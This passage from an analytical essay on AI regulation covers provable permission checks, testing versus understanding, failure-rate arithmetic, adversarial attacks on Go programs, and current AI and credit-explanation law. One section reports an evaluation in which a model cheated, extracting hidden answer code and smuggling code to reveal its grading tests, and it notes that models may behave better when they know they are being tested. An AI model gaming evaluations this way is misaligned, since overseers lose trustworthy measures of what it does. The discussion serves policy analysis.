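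A programmer puts a permission check between the model and the mail server. The check reads every recipient's address and discards the message if any address is outside the firm. Whatever input the model receives and whatever it drafts, the system therefore outputs either a message with only internal addresses or nothing at all.

The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it would still hold if the firm replaced the model with a better one, or even a malicious one. The proof is short because only one quantity matters, the address. Barbiero and colleagues describe this kind of shortcut.

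*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) argues for evaluating a system together with any external constraint on its output. By that standard, the agent obeys the rule even if the model inside it would write to a competitor if unconstrained. The paper adds that limits in code can replace human supervision only if the designers have formally described every situation where the limits must apply.

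Even here, that condition is hard to meet. All mail has to pass through the check, the agent must be unable to alter the check, and the list of internal addresses has to be right. If a colleague's account automatically forwards messages to a private address, the mail still leaves the firm. The agent might also be able to send information out another way, such as through a form on a website. And the guarantee covers only this one rule, so the agent can still send something false and insulting to everyone at the firm.

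The method works because code can read an address. It would not work for a rule against defamation, because no simple program can check whether a sentence is both false and damaging.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 can make proving things about programs look hopeless. It covers any property of what a program does that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can take an arbitrary program and always tell correctly whether it has the property.

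No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it ever sends mail outside the firm. If one could, it could also be used to determine whether any program *P* that sends no mail ever stops. Adding a last line that writes to an outsider once *P* has finished creates a new program that sends mail outside the firm if, and only if, *P* stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine whether a program stops for all programs.

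The theorem rules out software that can take any company's program and always determine whether it is safe. But a particular program may have a short proof, as the permission check does. A checker may also answer "don't know", and the law can treat that answer as a refusal. The proof-carrying code that Russell favours works this way, and it leaves the developer to find the proof, which is the hard part. Some safe programs would fail because nobody found a proof for them, but developers could respond by writing programs that are easier to prove things about.

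Rice's theorem also concerns programs with no limit on memory or running time. A neural network that does a fixed number of calculations on an input of limited length always finishes, so the theorem doesn't rule out checking it. In principle someone could try every input, but there are too many to do this in practice.

### Forecasting a model before training it

ControlAI wants developers to justify claims about a system before they build it. That calls for a forecast about a model that doesn't exist yet, and developers can make one such forecast fairly well. A language model's training loss measures how badly it predicts the next word, averaged over a very large amount of text. As developers use more computing power *C*, the loss usually falls along a smooth curve, roughly

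*L*(*C*) ≈ *L*₀ + *a* / *C*ᵇ

They estimate the constants *L*₀, *a* and *b* from small models and extend the curve to a larger one.

Particular abilities are harder to forecast. The loss is an average over a vast number of predictions that draw on many skills, so a sudden gain in one skill barely changes it. An ability may also depend on getting several steps right in a row. Suppose a task has ten steps. If the model gets each step right 70% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole task about 3% of the time. At 90% per step, that rises to 35%, and at 97%, to 74%. Steady improvement on each step therefore looks like a sudden jump on the whole task. Developers also train a model further after this stage and give it tools, and the original curve doesn't account for either.

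Orgad and colleagues note that many abilities improve predictably as models grow, but false statements and vulnerability to hostile inputs persist or even get worse. So a developer might accurately forecast the next model's loss and still not know whether an email agent built on it would act on a forged message from the finance director. With the permission check in place, the firm wouldn't need to know this to stop the agent from sending mail outside the company.

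### Stopping the system in time

A regulator can define control as the ability to stop or correct a system within a stated time. Testers can give the stop order at random moments while the system is working and measure how long it takes to reach a safe state. They should include moments when stopping would prevent the system from finishing its task, in case it then behaves differently. ISO/IEC's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) treats the effectiveness of control as testable. It recommends that a transfer of control ideally happen "within reasonable time, space, energy and complexity limits", but a regulator would have to replace "reasonable" with a number.

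The acceptable stopping time depends on how quickly harm happens. If an email agent sends 20 messages a second and takes a minute to stop, 1,200 messages go out before it does. Holding all outgoing mail in a queue for ten minutes would probably help more than a faster off switch. Some systems are too fast for any human to supervise. Manheim and Homewood mention fuel injection in cars, where engineers have to build in the limits beforehand.

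A stop button that works within a second is also of little use if the agent leaks information for three weeks before anybody notices. Manheim and Homewood reserve the word "control" for measures that operate before or during use, and "oversight" for governance and for review, mostly after the event. They argue that oversight requires understanding, because a reviewer who doesn't know what a certain kind of failure looks like won't find it. A clerk who glances at 500 drafts a day and approves them all is not controlling the agent, and they also warn against adding a person to the process only as a formality.

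Correcting a system is usually harder than stopping it. The firm could add a rule to the permission check within an hour, but if the fault is in the model's judgement, the firm might have to retrain the model and then test whether the fault is gone.

### A lookup table and a double pendulum

Nobody could really build a table of every possible email and the agent's reply to each, but if it existed, anyone could predict any reply by looking it up. A sufficiently patient inspector could read every reply and confirm that none goes outside the firm. But nobody would understand why the replies are what they are. The table would still partly pass Lipton's strictest test, because producing a single output takes only one step, though no one could take in the table as a whole.

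A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, is understandable but hard to predict. Its equations follow from Newton's laws and fit on a page, and a physicist can explain every term. But when it swings widely, a tiny error in measuring its starting position grows exponentially. If the error grows tenfold every second, measuring the start a thousand times more precisely extends an accurate forecast by only three seconds. It is still certain that the tip will never be further from the pivot than the combined length of the two arms, and that anyone can stop the pendulum by grabbing it.

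A law that required only understanding would therefore allow the pendulum and prohibit the table, while one that required only forecasts of individual outputs would do the reverse.

### Who chooses *D*, *S* and ε?

Every test leaves something for somebody to decide.

| Test | What somebody has to choose |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness of an explanation | The measure, *D* and the pass mark |
| Forecasting single outputs | The forecaster, the inputs and the pass mark |
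| Failure rate | *D*, *S* and ε |
| Guarantee | *X*, *S* and the assumptions the proof may use |
| Forecast before training | Which abilities to forecast, and how accurately |
| Control | Who can stop the system, *T*, and what counts as a safe state |

These choices can matter more than the wording of the law. Suppose the email agent, without its permission check, writes to an outsider on 1 in 100,000 ordinary messages and on 1 in 20 messages designed to trick it, and the regulator sets ε at 1 in 10,000. If *D* contains only ordinary messages, the agent passes with a failure rate one-tenth of the limit. If 1 in 100 messages is designed to trick it, the failure rate rises to about 1 in 2,000, five times the limit, and the agent fails.

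*S* is just as important. The permission check ensures that the agent never sends to an outside address, but it doesn't guarantee compliance with a rule that no confidential information may reach an outsider by any route, because a colleague might pass the message on.

Russell's very different limits for impersonation and for human extinction show that a single value of ε for all harms would make no sense. A limit per message can also be less strict than it sounds. A service that handles a billion messages a day could break the rule a thousand times daily and still meet a limit of one in a million.

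A legislature could reasonably decide *S*, at least in outline, and ε, because these depend on what society will not accept and how much risk people should bear. *D* is harder to assign, because the developer knows best how people use its product but also has the most to gain from a *D* full of easy cases. A regulator could add its own hostile inputs and keep them secret. In practice legislatures often leave such details to technical committees. Manheim and Homewood complain that the European Union's AI Act left standards groups to work out what meaningful human oversight is.

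A developer that can choose an easy *D* and a generous ε may need to do little more than test the large learned model it already has. If the regulator instead demands a guarantee for every *x* in *X*, testing won't be enough, and the developer will have to be able to prove things about at least the part of the system that enforces the rule.

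## Can testing take the place of understanding?

In medicine, testing often takes the place of understanding. Doctors gave patients aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise moods for more than fifty years without being sure why it helps. They relied on how patients responded. The best evidence of this kind comes from randomised trials, in which researchers randomly assign patients to get either the drug or an alternative. If one group then does much better, the drug is almost certainly the reason.

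Trials have also shown that some plausible explanations were wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, believing this made the cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed that it didn't. Researchers cut short a trial of high-dose beta-carotene in people at high risk of lung cancer because those taking it were developing the disease more often than those who weren't.

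Defenders of black-box software in medicine argue that regulators should judge a program by its accuracy and not insist on an explanation. A hospital that chooses a program it can understand over a more accurate one will miss diagnoses it could have made, and a doctor's own judgement is also partly opaque. But these defenders want regulators to approve a program only for a stated task, as they approve a drug for particular illnesses, and only after tests on data from several sources and a trial against current care.

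The argument from drug approval is hard to extend to large language models, because regulators approve drugs for specific conditions, while these models are used for a wide range of tasks. Even within medicine, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act on their own, though not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

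### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants confidence *C* that the true failure rate is below *p* needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −ln(1 − *C*) / *p*

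To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs about 3/*p* trials with no failures, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. A system with a failure rate of *p* or more would pass such a test at most one time in twenty.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed at 95% confidence | What that means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 patients | 3,000 patients | A large drug trial |
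| 1 in a million messages | 3 million messages | 300 days for an email agent that sends 10,000 a day |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph |
| 1 in a billion ten-hour flights | 3 billion flights | 3.4 million years on one computer |

A trial with 3,000 patients could easily miss a side effect that kills one person in 100,000. Doctors discover such effects after approval, a few patients at a time, and the regulator can then withdraw the drug. This approach is tolerable for drugs but poorly suited to failures that harm many people at once.

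The road example comes from *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. American drivers kill 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so a developer's cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they do no worse. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of just showing that it is no higher than the human rate, would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet.

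Testing for injuries takes far fewer miles than testing for deaths because injuries are more common. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury could be enough to show that a developer's cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

These calculations treat the car as if nobody knew anything about it except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that any developer would take precautions that give some confidence in the vehicle before it reaches the road. It argues that the better question is how much the driving adds to that confidence. This is more realistic, but some of the earlier confidence comes from knowing how the vehicle works, so a developer with a black box starts with less confidence.

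### One failure in a billion

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, concludes that testing cannot establish that software has no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running software that reliable on one computer would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a single failure. With 10,000 computers they would wait 114 years, and budgets rarely allow more than ten. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly finds that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

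Butler and Finelli also examined ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how quickly the failure rate falls, and extend the curve. They tried this with the records of a program whose first six bugs were already known. The fitted curve implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

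Developers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than independence would predict. To show that versions are independent at the required level, testers would have to do as much testing as they had hoped to avoid. A developer who uses one language model to check another has the same problem and can't simply multiply the two failure rates.

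Testing is more feasible when a system receives inputs slowly in use but testers can run them quickly. If a program handles one input a day in use and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the million-year wait shrinks to 1.3 years. Chatbots are somewhat like this, because a developer can run many copies at once, and three billion prompts are far easier to arrange than three billion flights. But somebody has to judge the three billion replies, and Butler and Finelli noted that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it. If the developer leaves the judging to another model, the failure count will omit any kind of failure that model can't recognise, however long the test runs.

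No number of trials would help with Russell's limit for human extinction, because the first failure would end the test.

### When conditions change after the test

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) reject the comparison with drugs and cars altogether. They argue that a test predicts future behaviour only if a causal theory connects the two, and that there is no such theory for deep learning. With cars, physics implies that a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h will also protect them at lower speeds. With drugs, researchers use biology and chemistry to decide which patients to include in a trial, for instance because body weight affects how strongly a drug acts.

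Their example is a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. The regulator writes a set of test questions, and by accident all the dangerous ones and none of the safe ones contain the word "help". A toy that refuses any request containing "help" gets full marks. It then answers a child who says "provide instructions for building a bomb".

The formula holds without any theory of how the toy works if the testers draw their questions at random from the requests children really make, and children go on making the same kinds of request. The regulator's mistake was to invent the questions. Stanovsky and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates a model's future behaviour. But their objection is right when the requests change, because the regulator then needs some knowledge of how the toy works to judge whether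 the old result still applies.

In one medical case, using the system would have changed the conditions it was tested under. A neural network trained to predict deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The records supported this, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care and the extra care saved many of them. More tests on records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the prediction. But if a hospital had used the network to decide who could safely go home, asthmatic patients would have lost the care that made the prediction true.

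People who favour testing reply that the network was accurate about what it predicted, and that choosing whom to treat is a different task that needs its own trial. That is fair, but somebody has to notice that the task has changed, which is easier if they can see that asthma lowers the risk the program predicts. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote treats opacity in medical software as a problem partly because it can make it harder to ensure that results carry over to new patients.

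The system may also change. Strictly speaking, an updated model is a new system, so the count of trials starts again. A firm that needs 300 days to test its email agent but replaces the underlying model every six months will never finish testing.

### When an opponent chooses the inputs

Diseases don't usually adapt to the treatments being tested. Bacteria are probably the closest thing medicine has to an opponent, because they evolve resistance, so an antibiotic can do well in its trials and later stop working. Software faces people who deliberately look for its weaknesses, and the experiments on Go programs measured how much difference that can make.

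In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, which is closely related to AlphaGo and was then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacking program by playing it repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could get the output of KataGo's network for any position, but it couldn't see or change the network's weights.

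Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The team then added a hand-written rule to stop KataGo from passing until it was safe, and trained a new attacker against the patched version. The new attacker found a different weakness, and got KataGo to leave a large ring of stones open to capture.

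The new attacker won 95.7% of games against the patched version of KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, which is enough to make it much stronger than any human. Even when the unpatched version searched ten million steps per move, the attacker won 72% of games. Yet the attackers lose to amateurs, and training them took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Human experts can learn the ring attack and use it to beat several superhuman programs.

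KataGo's developer added positions from the ring attack to the program's training, after which it never lost to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained that attacker a little further, and it won 92% of games. A separate attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games by inducing it to give away two stones for no reason. The developer also trained KataGo against the newer attacks, but another version of the ring attack beat the May 2024 program in 56% of games, even when KataGo used 65,536 steps of search per move.

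Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of attack and defence, training a defender against each new attacker. The final defender lost a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker won between 42% and 90% of games, winning least often when the defender searched most deeply. Replacing KataGo's network with a different type of network didn't remove the weakness either.

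At each stage, a regulator who tested the defended program against every known attack would have found it nearly perfect. Go should be an easy case, because an attacker can only place a stone or pass, while someone attacking a language model can type anything. Using deep search as a defence did make the later attacks less successful. A tester could usefully measure how much computing power it takes to find an attack that works, but this wouldn't show how often people will be willing to use that much.

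### When the system interferes with the test

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark it.

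The result depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. If a law required extra safeguards for models with a horizon above 100 hours, whether they applied to this model would depend only on the marking rule. METR did conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it relied on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend. A test for some simple forbidden act might be easier to mark than this test of ability, but the cheating would still matter if the model could hide the act from the testers.

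METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. This undermines the formula, which treats every trial without an observed failure as evidence of safety. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, and if a model behaves better during tests, passing them is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

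### Which systems can a regulator approve on tests alone?

A program that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina is a good candidate for relying on testing instead of understanding. It has one job, the patients aren't trying to fool it, and specialists can check its answers. Its mistakes are common enough to count in a test of a few thousand cases, and the hospital can repeat the test when it buys a new camera or starts treating a different population. Insisting that doctors understand the network would probably leave some patients without a correct diagnosis and do little to help them.

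Testing is only partly enough for driverless cars. Tests before release can show that the injury rate is tolerable, but for deaths the regulator needs other evidence, or has to allow a limited number of cars onto the road and watch what happens. Testing works less well for an email agent that receives messages from strangers, because an attacker can keep rewriting a message until one works. The firm would do better to rely on the permission check, which it can prove correct, than on any number of test messages.

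Testing is least adequate for general-purpose models, the systems that worry Russell most. Their range of inputs isn't fixed, some of their users will be hostile, and a single breach of a red line on biological weapons might be disastrous. Regulators should still run tests, because they can show that such a model is unsafe, but passing them isn't enough to justify approval.

The limits of testing don't by themselves favour component-based designs. Butler and Finelli were writing about conventional software, which engineers also can't test to a failure rate of one in a billion. The builder of a component-based system therefore needs some other kind of evidence too, and the design helps only if it makes that evidence easier to produce.

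## What do laws in force require, and how have companies complied?

Legislatures have asked for much less than Russell does. Existing AI laws in the European Union and the United States mostly require companies to disclose information to regulators, customers or the public. A few require a particular result, usually in loose terms such as "appropriate" accuracy. None of the laws in the table requires developers to build from components, and none plainly forbids selling a product on the grounds that nobody understands the network inside it.

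| Law or guidance | What it mainly asks for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 (transparency) | A result, plus information | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (human oversight) | A result, plus one design feature | Same |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 (accuracy and robustness) | A result | Same |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 (explanation of decisions) | Information | Depends on the same high-risk categories |
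| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Information, plus a result that the developer defines | Voluntary route to meeting duties already in force |
| California's SB 53 | Information | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Information | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Information | In force since 2018 |
| US credit law | Information | In force since the 1970s |
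| US model-risk guidance for banks | Good practice, with no enforceable standard | Revised in April 2026 |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Information | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts heavy requirements on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of what they are used for, such as recruiting staff, marking exams or deciding who gets credit. Others are parts of products that already need safety approval, such as lifts and medical devices. The Act calls the company that makes a system the provider and the organisation that uses it, such as a bank, the deployer.

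Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design and develop a system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to understand its output and use it properly, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page. Although this is worded as a design standard, it is in substance a performance standard, because any design will do if the deployer's staff can interpret the output. A short list of rules might meet it, and so might a neural network with a post-hoc explanation attached.

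The rest of Article 13 lists what the instructions for use must contain, including the system's purpose, its measured accuracy, the circumstances that might reduce that accuracy, and any foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system can't explain anything might argue that this item doesn't apply, though it would still have to meet the general duty.

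Article 14 requires providers to build systems that people can oversee while using them. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, and override it. The system must also have a stop button or a similar way to halt it safely. This is about as close as these articles come to prescribing a design, and an engineer can add a stop button to a system whose inner workings no one understands.

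Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, but sets no maximum failure rate. The provider measures the accuracy and declares it in the instructions. Until technical standards are more specific, the provider has a lot of influence over *D*, the inputs it tests on, and ε, the failure rate it treats as acceptable.

Under Article 86, someone who is refused a job or a loan partly on the basis of a high-risk system's output has the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could probably comply by saying that it relied mostly on a credit model and that the applicant's debts were the main factor. It wouldn't have to explain how the model turned the debts into a score.

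Nobody knows how companies will comply with Articles 13 to 15, because these articles don't apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the transparency duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Articles 14 and 15 belong to the same section of the Act. One argument for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Article 86 covers only decisions that rely on a high-risk system, so it is unlikely to help many people before those dates.

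### Duties on the largest models

The AI Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

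Under the safety chapter, a developer decides in advance how much risk it would accept from its model, such as the risk that the model helps someone make a biological weapon. It then evaluates the model, goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, and must report its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. As Russell wants, the chapter demands a result and does so before release. But the developer sets the acceptable level of risk, whereas under Russell's scheme the law would set it.

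Interpretability has a small role in the code. The code lists a lack of explainability among many things that can add to a model's risk. Its examples of safeguards include ways to read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and techniques that give high-confidence quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour. Those guarantees are close to what Russell asks for. But a developer can choose other safeguards from these examples, such as filtering outputs or training the model to refuse certain requests.

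California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and then follow it. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, including for breaking its own framework. However, the law doesn't set the level of safety a framework must achieve. The biggest developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily, so they didn't have to redesign their models to comply.

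New York's RAISE Act is now similar. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that prohibition. Illinois has a law of the same type. According to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, all three states' laws concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

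Colorado made a similar retreat. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent their systems from discriminating unlawfully. In May 2026, before it took effect, the governor signed a replacement that relies on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

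In both states, lawmakers dropped a duty to achieve a result but kept a duty to inform. One likely reason is that a company can always publish a document but may not be able to make a large learned model meet a safety target.

The state laws may not last. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but an executive order can't repeal them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, although one of its sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws stand. There was still no comprehensive federal AI law at the start of December 2026, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

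### The refused phone contract

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes an important decision about them. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the particular decision.

The EU Court of Justice dealt with this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. She wanted to know how the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had reached that rating.

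The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data to get that result. Neither the algorithm nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough, because she couldn't be expected to follow either. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough. If an agency claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

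The ruling gives an agency with a simple model little advantage. Publishing the whole model doesn't satisfy the court, even if a specialist could read it easily. An agency with a black box can change the applicant's income from €1,500 to €2,000 a month, run the model again and report whether the answer changes, without knowing how the model works inside. This explanation would be limited but faithful, since it describes what the model does with the changed input.

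### US credit refusals since the 1970s

The longest-running test of a legal duty to explain decisions is in US lending. Since the Equal Credit Opportunity Act was amended in 1976, a lender that refuses an applicant has had to give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. Under these rules, saying that the applicant's score was too low doesn't count as a specific reason.

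The reason a lender gives for refusing credit has to be the real one. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) describes a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a good credit score and a steady job. The bank doubted that his income would continue. The journal advised against citing "insufficient income", because his current income was sufficient, or "immigration status", because that wasn't the bank's reason. It suggested something like "unable to determine continuation or stability of income".

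The duty is narrower than it sounds, though. According to the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender must name the factors it actually considered or scored, but needn't say how or why they counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether it was too short. The lender must disclose a factor that was a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if its connection with repaying a loan is unclear. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, according to the commentary.

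These rules favour systems with separate stages in one respect, because a clear hand-over between stages lets the lender know where to look for the reasons for a refusal. Suppose a lender scores each application by computer and then has an employee review those that pass. If an applicant fails the scoring, the reasons must come from the score. If the employee refuses an applicant who passed, the reasons must come from the employee's review, even if the computer had considered the same facts. In a borderline case that needs both stages to decide, the reasons must come from both.

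Lenders can't comply just by buying a component that comes with an explanation. Another federal law requires them to disclose the key factors behind a credit score they used in refusing credit. But under the CFPB's commentary, disclosing those factors does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal itself. The lender may have combined the score with other information, so explaining the score might not explain the decision.

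### How lenders made their models explainable

The simplest solution is a scorecard, which awards points for each fact about the applicant, such as 40 for a clean payment record and 15 for five years at the same address, and adds them up. The lender can find the reasons for a refusal by seeing where the applicant lost the most points. Lenders used scorecards well before 1976, so the law can't have caused them to adopt the method, though it gave them another reason to keep it.

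Some lenders use more complex models but constrain them so that improving one input never lowers an applicant's score if everything else stays the same. Without this constraint, an accident in the training data might lead a model to score someone with two missed payments lower than an otherwise identical applicant with three. A refusal letter that blamed "missed payments" would then be misleading. Training software can enforce the constraint by rejecting any change to the model that breaks it.

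This design change makes one aspect of behaviour predictable for every input, but it isn't component-based design. The developer still trains a single model, and the constraint applies to how its output relates to its inputs, without giving any internal part a stated function.

Other lenders leave the model as it is and calculate reasons afterwards. A popular method uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its members. In credit, the method takes the gap between the applicant's score and another person's and divides it among the facts about the applicant.

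Suppose a lender's model uses only the length of someone's credit history and the size of their card balances. The pass mark is 620, and the model gives these scores:

| Credit history | Low balances | Medium balances | High balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 700 | 670 | 660 |
| 3 years | 690 | 620 | 610 |
| 1 year | 680 | 590 | 580 |

An applicant with a one-year credit history and high balances scores 580, so the lender refuses her. To find out why, the lender compares her with a strong applicant who has a ten-year history, low balances and a score of 700, and has to explain the 120-point gap.

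Changing the strong applicant's history to one year costs 20 points (700 to 680), and then raising the balances costs another 100 (680 to 580). If the lender changes the balances first, they cost only 40 points (700 to 660), and the shorter history then costs 80 (660 to 580). The Shapley value of each factor is its average cost over both orders:

history: (20 + 80) / 2 = 50

balances: (100 + 40) / 2 = 70

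The two values add up to the whole gap, and the main reason for the refusal is her card balances.

But the lender could just as well compare her with someone who only just passed, with a three-year history, medium balances and a score of 620. In either order, her shorter history now lowers her score by 30 points and her higher balances lower it by 10. The main reason is now her short credit history, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

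Both comparisons are reasonable. For scoring systems, the CFPB's commentary accepts two similar ways of choosing reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the passing minimum, or with the average among all applicants. Those averages can differ, so the two methods can produce different reasons. The model in the table also satisfies the constraint that a better input never lowers a score. This ensures that the named factors did count against her, but it doesn't determine which was the most important.

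She also can't tell from either answer what to do. Paying her balances down to a low level would raise her score to 680 and get her the loan immediately, while two more years of credit history would only raise it to 610. It would be more useful to tell her what would have changed the result, which is the type of explanation the Court of Justice suggested.

Correlated factors add a further complication. Suppose a model uses only income, but everyone in a certain postcode has the same low income. For an applicant from that postcode, one version of the Shapley method leaves out a factor by substituting values from any other applicants, and it correctly gives postcode a value of zero. Another version estimates the missing factor from similar applicants. Her postcode then reveals her income, so the method gives the two factors equal values. A lender that named postcode as a reason would break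 the CFPB's rule that reasons must relate only to factors actually scored. A regulator looking for hidden discrimination might still want to see the second result.

With *n* factors there are *n*! possible orders, or over three million for ten factors, so software usually estimates the average or uses a shortcut suited to the type of model. A scorecard requires neither, because each factor changes the score by the same number of points whatever the order. Once a lender has chosen a baseline for comparison, it can read the Shapley values from the card.

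### Changes by US regulators in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 the CFPB told lenders in a circular that they could not lawfully use a model to decide on credit if it was too complex or opaque for them to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. It warned in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the accuracy of those explanations, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. This was probably the closest a US financial regulator came to treating opacity as a reason not to use a model.

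The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with a later one warning lenders not to rely blindly on sample forms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). It withdrew 67 documents in the same notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), without disputing the content of any. Lenders still have to give specific reasons, but the CFPB no longer has a stated position on explaining complex models.

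A new version of Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three main changes, none of which concerns reasons for refusal. In one of them, the CFPB removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group more than others, even if the lender had not intended this. Lenders that had looked inside their models to find such effects now have less reason to do so under this regulation.

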